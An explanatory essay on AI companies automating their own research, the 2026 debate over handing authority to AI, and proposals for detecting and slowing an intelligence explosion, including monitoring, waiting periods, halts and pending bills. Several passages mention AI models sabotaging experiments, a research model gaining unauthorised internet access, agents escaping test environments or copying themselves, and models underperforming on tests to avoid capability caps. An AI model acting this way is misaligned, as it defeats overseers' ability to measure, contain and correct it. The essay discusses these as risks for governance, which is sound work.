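Pensioners mostly do no paid work, yet in many democracies they have a great deal of political influence because they vote. If elections remain free and governments obey the results, citizens without jobs could vote themselves a share of the wealth AI creates. But today's pensioners live in countries that still need workers, soldiers and officials, many of whom would resist if a government cancelled an election. It is unknown whether governments would still obey election results if AI replaced these people. It would be safer to establish a claim to the gains, for instance through publicly owned shares in AI companies, while workers' labour is still needed.

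AI leaders disagree about how likely AI is to displace human labour on a very large scale. In May 2026 the Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah called it "a real possibility", while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, thought a jobs apocalypse unlikely (Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* (2026)).

Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, said in a lecture that someone told five or ten years ago what AI can do today would probably have predicted much higher unemployment, as The Harvard Crimson reported in *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). This is a fair warning against assuming that AI will immediately replace people once it can do their work. But present systems still need people to direct and correct them, so their effect on jobs is weak evidence about systems that wouldn't. Ball conceded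 that if autonomous AI companies began to beat human competitors, society might have to abandon many basic principles of liberalism.

### The November 2026 dispute

In autumn 2026 a public argument began over whether people should voluntarily give up some control. In a lecture, Ball used the term "silent consensus" for a belief he saw across the AI industry, that AI would inevitably replace people as the main force in society. He said that he despised this belief, and that people held it because they thought the outcome was inevitable, not because they thought it was good. He published a version of the lecture on 18 November (Ball (2026), in *The Silent Consensus*).

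*Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes a conversation with someone building AI at a large laboratory. The developer expected an AI, hopefully a benevolent one, to rule over humanity permanently. He did not want this, but he saw no other outcome once superintelligence existed, and he was more afraid that everyone would die.

*Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026), published by the news site Axios on 25 November, reported that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. They reason, much as supporters of self-driving cars do, that if AI can be shown to prevent disasters or cure diseases better than any person, keeping people in charge means more people die. Wang, by then Meta's AI chief, had written that people should not accept a "handover"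 of society to AI, and Altman had also defended human agency, though neither named Anthropic.

The report also included Amodei's earlier remarks. In February he said that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases" people would really want to turn decisions over to AI. In a 2024 essay he imagined an economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people, perhaps using principles derived from human values. But he also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. Anthropic told Axios that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

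Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will, but Axios stood by its report. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026), a Newsweek report, gives Amodei's view that neither efficiency nor security could justify giving up democratic legitimacy or people's right to govern themselves. He distinguished between letting AI govern and letting it complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He favoured letting AI complete tasks in many cases, but thought society might need to limit its freedom to build its own successors.

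Anthropic's CEO also accused rival executives of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning". He said they repeated slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products (Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). Everyone involved had a commercial interest. Anthropic had listed its shares the week before, Altman and Wang work for its competitors, and all three companies sell systems that do more and more work without supervision.

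The evidence about Anthropic's staff comes from unnamed people, and "some employees" could mean five or five hundred. Amodei's remarks are on record, and most of them fit the distinction he drew. His description of an economy in which AI decides what to reward fits less well, because deciding who gets what is a large part of governing, but he offered it as only one possible future. The Straits Times noted that his reply did not address the earlier remarks. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports a handover, and says other Anthropic leaders have been more explicit.

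The distinction between giving AI tasks and letting it govern is useful, but a society could move from one to the other without deciding to. The Washington Times (2025) reported that in July 2025 Altman described this as one of three "scary categories" of AI risk, in which AI becomes so deeply embedded in society that people cannot understand what it is doing but have to rely on it. This could happen without anyone meaning harm. Each ministry could keep handing over decisions that AI makes better, and after some years no official would remember how to do the job.

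A practical test of human control is whether people could take back the decisions they had handed to AI. A city that lets AI control its traffic lights can return to fixed timers the same afternoon, but a government could not do the same with tax, welfare and defence systems that only AI understands, even if the law still gave ministers the final say.

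## How an explosion could be detected and slowed

People can take decisions back from AI only if they notice in time that they are losing control. In an intelligence explosion, the earliest signs would appear inside an AI company, in how much of its research AI does, how quickly its models improve and what it uses its chips for.

### Signs that an explosion has begun

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, proposed 14 measures that companies, governments and outside researchers could track. Alan Chan is also the first author of the September paper on intelligence explosions, but this one appeared in March. These are some of the measures most relevant to an explosion:

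| Measure | Possible sign of an explosion | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of research done by AI | AI takes over the choice of experiments as well as the coding | Companies; Anthropic and OpenAI publish some figures |
| Compute needed to reach a fixed score | It falls faster every year | Outsiders can estimate it for released models, but only companies can for internal ones |
| Division of compute among uses | Chips move from customers to the company's own agents | Companies; Anthropic has published a snapshot, and outsiders can make rough estimates |
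| Compute's share of research spending | Spending on chips grows much faster than spending on staff | Companies |
| AI's role in major decisions | Managers adopt its advice on training runs almost unchanged | Companies |
| Attempts by AI to subvert research | They become more frequent or more serious | Companies, if their monitoring catches them |

How a company divides its compute might give the earliest warning, because it has to assign chips to its automated researchers before they can speed anything up. Suppose a company raises the share of its chips running these researchers from 5% to 25% over three months. Its automated workforce would grow fivefold without the company hiring anyone or building anything, so outsiders would see no change in its job advertisements or in satellite photographs of its data centres.

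The compute needed to reach a fixed score measures progress more directly, but it can mislead. The compute needed to score 50% might keep falling while the best score anyone can reach stays at 75%. A company might also become more efficient by scaling up its training or improving its data, with little help from artificial researchers. Compute's share of spending is ambiguous too, since it was already rising before 2024, when people still did nearly all the research.

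Chan and colleagues therefore recommend reading the measures together. If AI plays a larger part in major decisions while defects in its work become more common, the company may have a growing "oversight gap", the difference between how much checking its research needs and how much it gets. This gap can widen even if no one becomes careless. If agents run twice as many experiments and the same ten people check them, each experiment gets half the attention.

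Companies can also test their monitoring by telling a model to sabotage experiments in a sealed copy of the research system, then counting how many attempts the monitoring catches. A catch rate of 60% would be a clear warning, but even 99% would be less reassuring than it sounds, because a model acting on its own might cheat in ways the testers had not thought of.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that Anthropic and OpenAI both publish measures of automation, but neither has proposed values at which those measures would trigger limits. Anthropic's safety policy does set a threshold for the pace of progress, at twice the earlier rate. But METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration was too uncertain to show whether the company had crossed it, so even a clear threshold can leave room for dispute.

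Measurement also takes time. METR's staff spent eleven weeks on that estimate, and at ten times today's pace, that is long enough for what would now be more than two years of progress. A warning system for an explosion would need figures produced automatically every week or month, with longer investigations to check them afterwards.

### What companies have to report

California and New York both passed laws on frontier AI in 2025, and the European Union has a code of practice for general-purpose models. In their September paper, Chan and colleagues cite all three as examples of rules that leave gaps in reporting on internal research. A company could therefore hand most of its research to AI without having to report standard figures on it to any government.

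They suggest that governments consider requiring such figures, at least from companies whose systems are best at AI research. The reports would cover the extent of automation, the pace of progress, any incidents involving internal systems, and how each company divides its research spending between people, experiments and running artificial researchers. Economists need that breakdown to improve their estimates of r, so the reports would help settle whether an explosion is likely as well as whether one has started.

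Companies have good reason to keep some of this private, because a rival could learn a lot from how they allocate their chips. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect the most sensitive measures confidentially, perhaps publishing only totals for the whole industry. But totals can hide a large change at one company. If five equally large companies each use 10% of their compute to run artificial researchers, and one of them jumps to 60%, the industry average rises only to 20%. The government would have to examine each company's figures even if the public saw only the average.

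In September 2026, six companies signed a White House accord on "super intelligence", promising internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord is voluntary, but Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering giving it legal force.

### Evaluators inside the companies

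On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that staff from METR had begun work with access similar to an employee's. Boero (2026) writes in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that there are six of them and that the company cannot veto what they publish. They have desks and computers at the company and can use its internal tools. But Anthropic can make them remove certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's other evaluators, which include the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, have less access and more limited rights to publish.

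OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask the group to delay publication.

METR's November assessment of Anthropic shows how such limits work in practice. METR was free to share its overall conclusions about risk and to say whether they depended on evidence that Anthropic had removed. Because they did, METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers know that something is missing and roughly how much it matters, but they have to trust METR's reading of it. That requires a lot of trust, because METR says much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

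The findings also came late. In METR's view, Anthropic's models of 15 July might have crossed an early-warning threshold, but METR didn't publish this view until 5 November, almost four months later. If AI progress were ten times faster, the same delay would leave the public behind by about three years of progress at today's pace.

Anthropic compares these evaluators to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside large banks. Chan and colleagues also mention bank supervision and the inspectors at American nuclear plants. Those officials work for agencies that can order a bank or plant to change what it does. METR is a nonprofit whose main power is to publish, so its findings can slow an explosion only if the company or a government acts on them.

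### Tools for slowing automated research

Most of the tools in this table appear in the September paper by Chan and colleagues. The triggers are mainly illustrative because few people have proposed exact ones.

| Tool | How it works | Possible trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions on further development | A company may not go on until it has met set safety requirements | Its monitoring misses too many planted acts of sabotage |
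| Cap on capability growth | Capabilities may rise only by a fixed amount in a given period | A combined test score reaches the limit early |
| Waiting period | A company may not use a new model for AI research for a set time | The company finishes a significantly more capable model |
| Halting particular workloads | A company or data centre stops one training run or group of agents | Agents break out of their test environment |
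| Verified international pause | Countries stop certain work and check on one another | Governments agree that nobody can safely control the next systems |

A cap on capability growth targets the explosion most directly. If each year's limit were the progress companies now make in a year, a company moving ten times as fast would reach it in about five weeks and have to wait the other 47. But someone has to choose how to measure capability. A company that knew high test scores would trigger a halt would have a reason to make its models do worse on the tests, and a measure with as wide a margin of error as METR's estimate could lead to halting a company that had not reached the limit or missing one that had.

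Waiting periods avoid much of this problem because dates are easier to check than capabilities. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) makes a waiting period one of five principles for American legislation, alongside risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, and government power over the pace of the frontier. Amodei proposes that companies initially wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve the capabilities of its successors. A qualified agency could extend the wait substantially. He wants to draw the line somewhere between routine uses of AI, such as writing code that filters data, and "full" recursive self-improvement.

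The effect depends on how long a generation of models takes to develop. The table below shows the pace that remains if all capability research stops during the wait.

| Development time per generation | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 87% | 60% | 50% |
| 30 days | 68% | 33% | 25% |
| 7 days | 33% | 10% | 7% |

A fixed wait therefore slows progress only a little now but a great deal during an explosion. It also keeps the generation time from shrinking towards zero, which by Ord's theorem rules out singular growth. Even a 14-day wait allows at most 26 generations a year, and a 90-day wait about four.

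The real slowdown would be smaller than the table shows, because people and older models could continue research during the wait. A company might also make each generation a larger step, or improve one model through many small rounds of post-training, none of which produces a model that counts as "significantly more capable". Lawmakers would have to decide how many small improvements add up to a new model.

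Halting a workload is the quickest tool. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order, though deciding to give the order takes longer. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments work out procedures with data centre operators as well as AI companies, which would involve someone outside the company that owns the research, with less to lose by stopping it. They also suggest confining some automated research to networks with no outside connection, so that an agent cannot copy itself elsewhere before anyone halts it.

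An international pause requires much more preparation. Each government would need to know that the others had stopped. Large training runs at least leave physical traces, since they use many chips and a lot of electricity. *Verifying international agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of verification for rules on large-scale development. Several independent checks are useful because a country that falsified its electricity records would still have to account for its chips and keep its engineers quiet. Amodei welcomed White House steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, though a hotline can't show either side that the other has switched anything off.

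### The pauses so far

In an open letter on 28 July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). They asked for this because every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The letter, which later reached 1,171 signatures, does not call for a pause.

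The signatories included Jared Kaplan of Anthropic and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. In September Pachocki published *An Alien Mind*, which Chan and colleagues cite as evidence that leading companies intend to automate AI research. Pachocki is therefore in the position the letter describes, helping to build a technology while asking for the means to slow it. Another signatory, John Schulman of Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing these mechanisms before the government got involved.

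OpenAI soon had its own reasons to pause. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, Axios reported. A research model later gained limited access to the internet, and the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. When it resumed, it cut frontier training off from the live internet and had its strongest models continually test the containment. It also began requiring a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release.

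Anthropic slowed down without an incident. It delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and said it would wait longer if its security was not good enough by then. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the delay helped the company move staff to security and fix more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that over 100 people moved to safety work and that Amodei called the delay "very substantial".

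Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training any new frontier model before using it for capability research. That is far less than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants the law to require of everyone. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates that if humans lose control of AI after six more generations, six such waits would delay that by 84 days. He compares the industry to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour when he should stop.

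The comparison is fair if the cliff is as close as Häggström believes. But the pauses showed that companies in a close race can stop for days or weeks, find useful things to do in the meantime, and start again. They have not shown that a company would stop for a year, or at all when a rival was about to overtake it.

### The American bills

No American law yet requires a company to slow its AI research. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares three major proposals in Congress. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. In early December, California lawmakers introduced a bill aimed specifically at automated research.

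| Proposal | What sets it apart | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Sets no binding federal safety standards | Revised proposal |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Requires approval before a company releases an advanced model | Proposal |
| SAFE AI Act | Puts government evaluators inside companies, makes developers liable for their models' unintended actions against others, and lets the government limit how fast capabilities grow | Discussion draft with one Republican backer |
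| California's SB 27 (State Senator Josh Becker) | Caps the share of compute used for frontier AI research and delays the use of new models in it | Introduced |

Approval before release would come too late for an explosion driven by models that a company never releases. The SAFE AI Act deals with this better, but most of its measures would take effect only 18 months after it passed. If AI were progressing at ten times today's pace, those 18 months would contain 15 years of progress at today's pace. In the gentler 17-month example, where the pace gradually rises from today's level to ten times that, the 18 months would contain a little over four years of software progress. Even with no acceleration, if the act passed in mid-2027, most of it would take effect at the end of 2028, by which time Clark thinks AI will probably be able to train its own successor.

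Congress could shorten this delay by making simple duties, such as reporting incidents and obeying an order to halt, start on the day the law passes. Detailed standards could follow.

SB 27's limits would start on 1 April 2027 and apply to companies that have spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research in a year and trained at least one model with more than 10²⁵ operations. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, expect the compute cap to slow research immediately and the delay to matter more once AI does the research. During the delay, a company could still sell access to the new model and use it for safety work. The bill does not yet set the size of the cap or the length of the delay. Lifland and colleagues, who support the bill and have advised one of its co-sponsors, think it might, "quite optimistically", gain a year or so.

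Lifland and colleagues worry mainly that smaller models are exempt from the delay. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every 4.5 months, as in the 17-month example, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today could fall below the 10²⁵ limit in about 15 months. At ten times that pace, it would take six weeks. They also think that small new models may already be better than the older, larger ones companies would have to keep using during a delay of several months. They would remove or rewrite the exemption.

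Companies could also choose whichever way of counting compute makes their research share look smallest, or have start-ups do the research for them. Independent checks of how companies divide their compute would begin only in October 2028, 18 months after the cap, so until then the state would have to rely largely on what companies report.

### Would rivals and cheats defeat the rules?

The most common objection is that slowing down lets someone else catch up. Two 60-day waits could use up the four-month lead that the best closed models have over open ones. A law that makes every leading company wait is a good answer within one country, but there is only a partial answer between countries. Amodei opposes a general pause partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. He would combine limits at home with talks with China and restrictions on chip exports. That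 could work while China lacked enough chips to catch up, but better algorithms would make the restrictions less effective every year.

Some people think a company should stop even if nobody else does, a position its supporters call SURA, short for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". Scott Alexander argued against it in an essay, and Zvi Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin wrote replies defending it. Häggström says anyone on track to destroy the world should take every chance to delay, unconditionally. Amodei's strategy depends on the opposite judgement. He thinks a leading company can get the rest of the industry to adopt better safety practices, though he concedes that being ahead also speeds up the field. His argument is stronger for practices that other companies copy. They have begun to accept embedded evaluators, but the evidence that they would copy a long wait is much weaker.

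Hidden training is a harder problem. Inspectors could probably find a run that needed 100,000 chips. But if efficiency improves threefold a year, the same result takes about 11,000 chips after two years and 1,200 after four. Research on algorithms can need even fewer, and it can look like ordinary computing. Evaluators inside a company might notice such work, and employees might report it, but neither helps much in a country that keeps inspectors out and punishes whistleblowers. Nobody has a complete solution. A verified pause could, with reasonable confidence, delay an explosion by a few years, but it would become harder to enforce the longer it lasted.

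### Would the wrong people benefit?

Well-drafted rules can make it harder for a government to use these powers to favour one company, an abuse the September paper warns about. If the same published threshold applies to everyone, a company that receives a halt order can show a court that its favoured rival crossed the threshold too. This protection is weaker when the evidence is secret, as much of it would be in a real emergency.

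Different kinds of critics complain that rules protect incumbents. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that an industry shapes for its own benefit (Axios' *AI leaders beg*, December 2026). Terry (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the plan has met with a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, favours regulation but objects to letting the industry police itself or letting the leading company decide how fast every company develops AI.

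Sacks's objection is correct about some rules. If audits cost every developer $20 million a year, they would take 2% of a $1 billion research budget and 20% of a $100 million one. Size thresholds like the one in SB 27 largely solve this problem, although they also create the loophole for start-ups. A waiting period hurts the leading developer most, because it has the best model to keep idle. Legislators can answer Karpf's objection more simply, by taking advice from people who don't work for AI companies.

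Slowing AI also delays its benefits. A waiting period delays fewer of them than a pause, because customers and doctors can use the new model while the company's own researchers wait, but it still delays the next model. If that model would help save a million lives a year, a 90-day delay could mean about 250,000 more deaths. On a simple count of lives, the delay would still be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than about one in 32,000. Someone who thinks extinction is a real possibility will easily believe that it would, but nobody can measure how much a 90-day delay would reduce the risk, and it would help very little if companies did nothing useful with the time.
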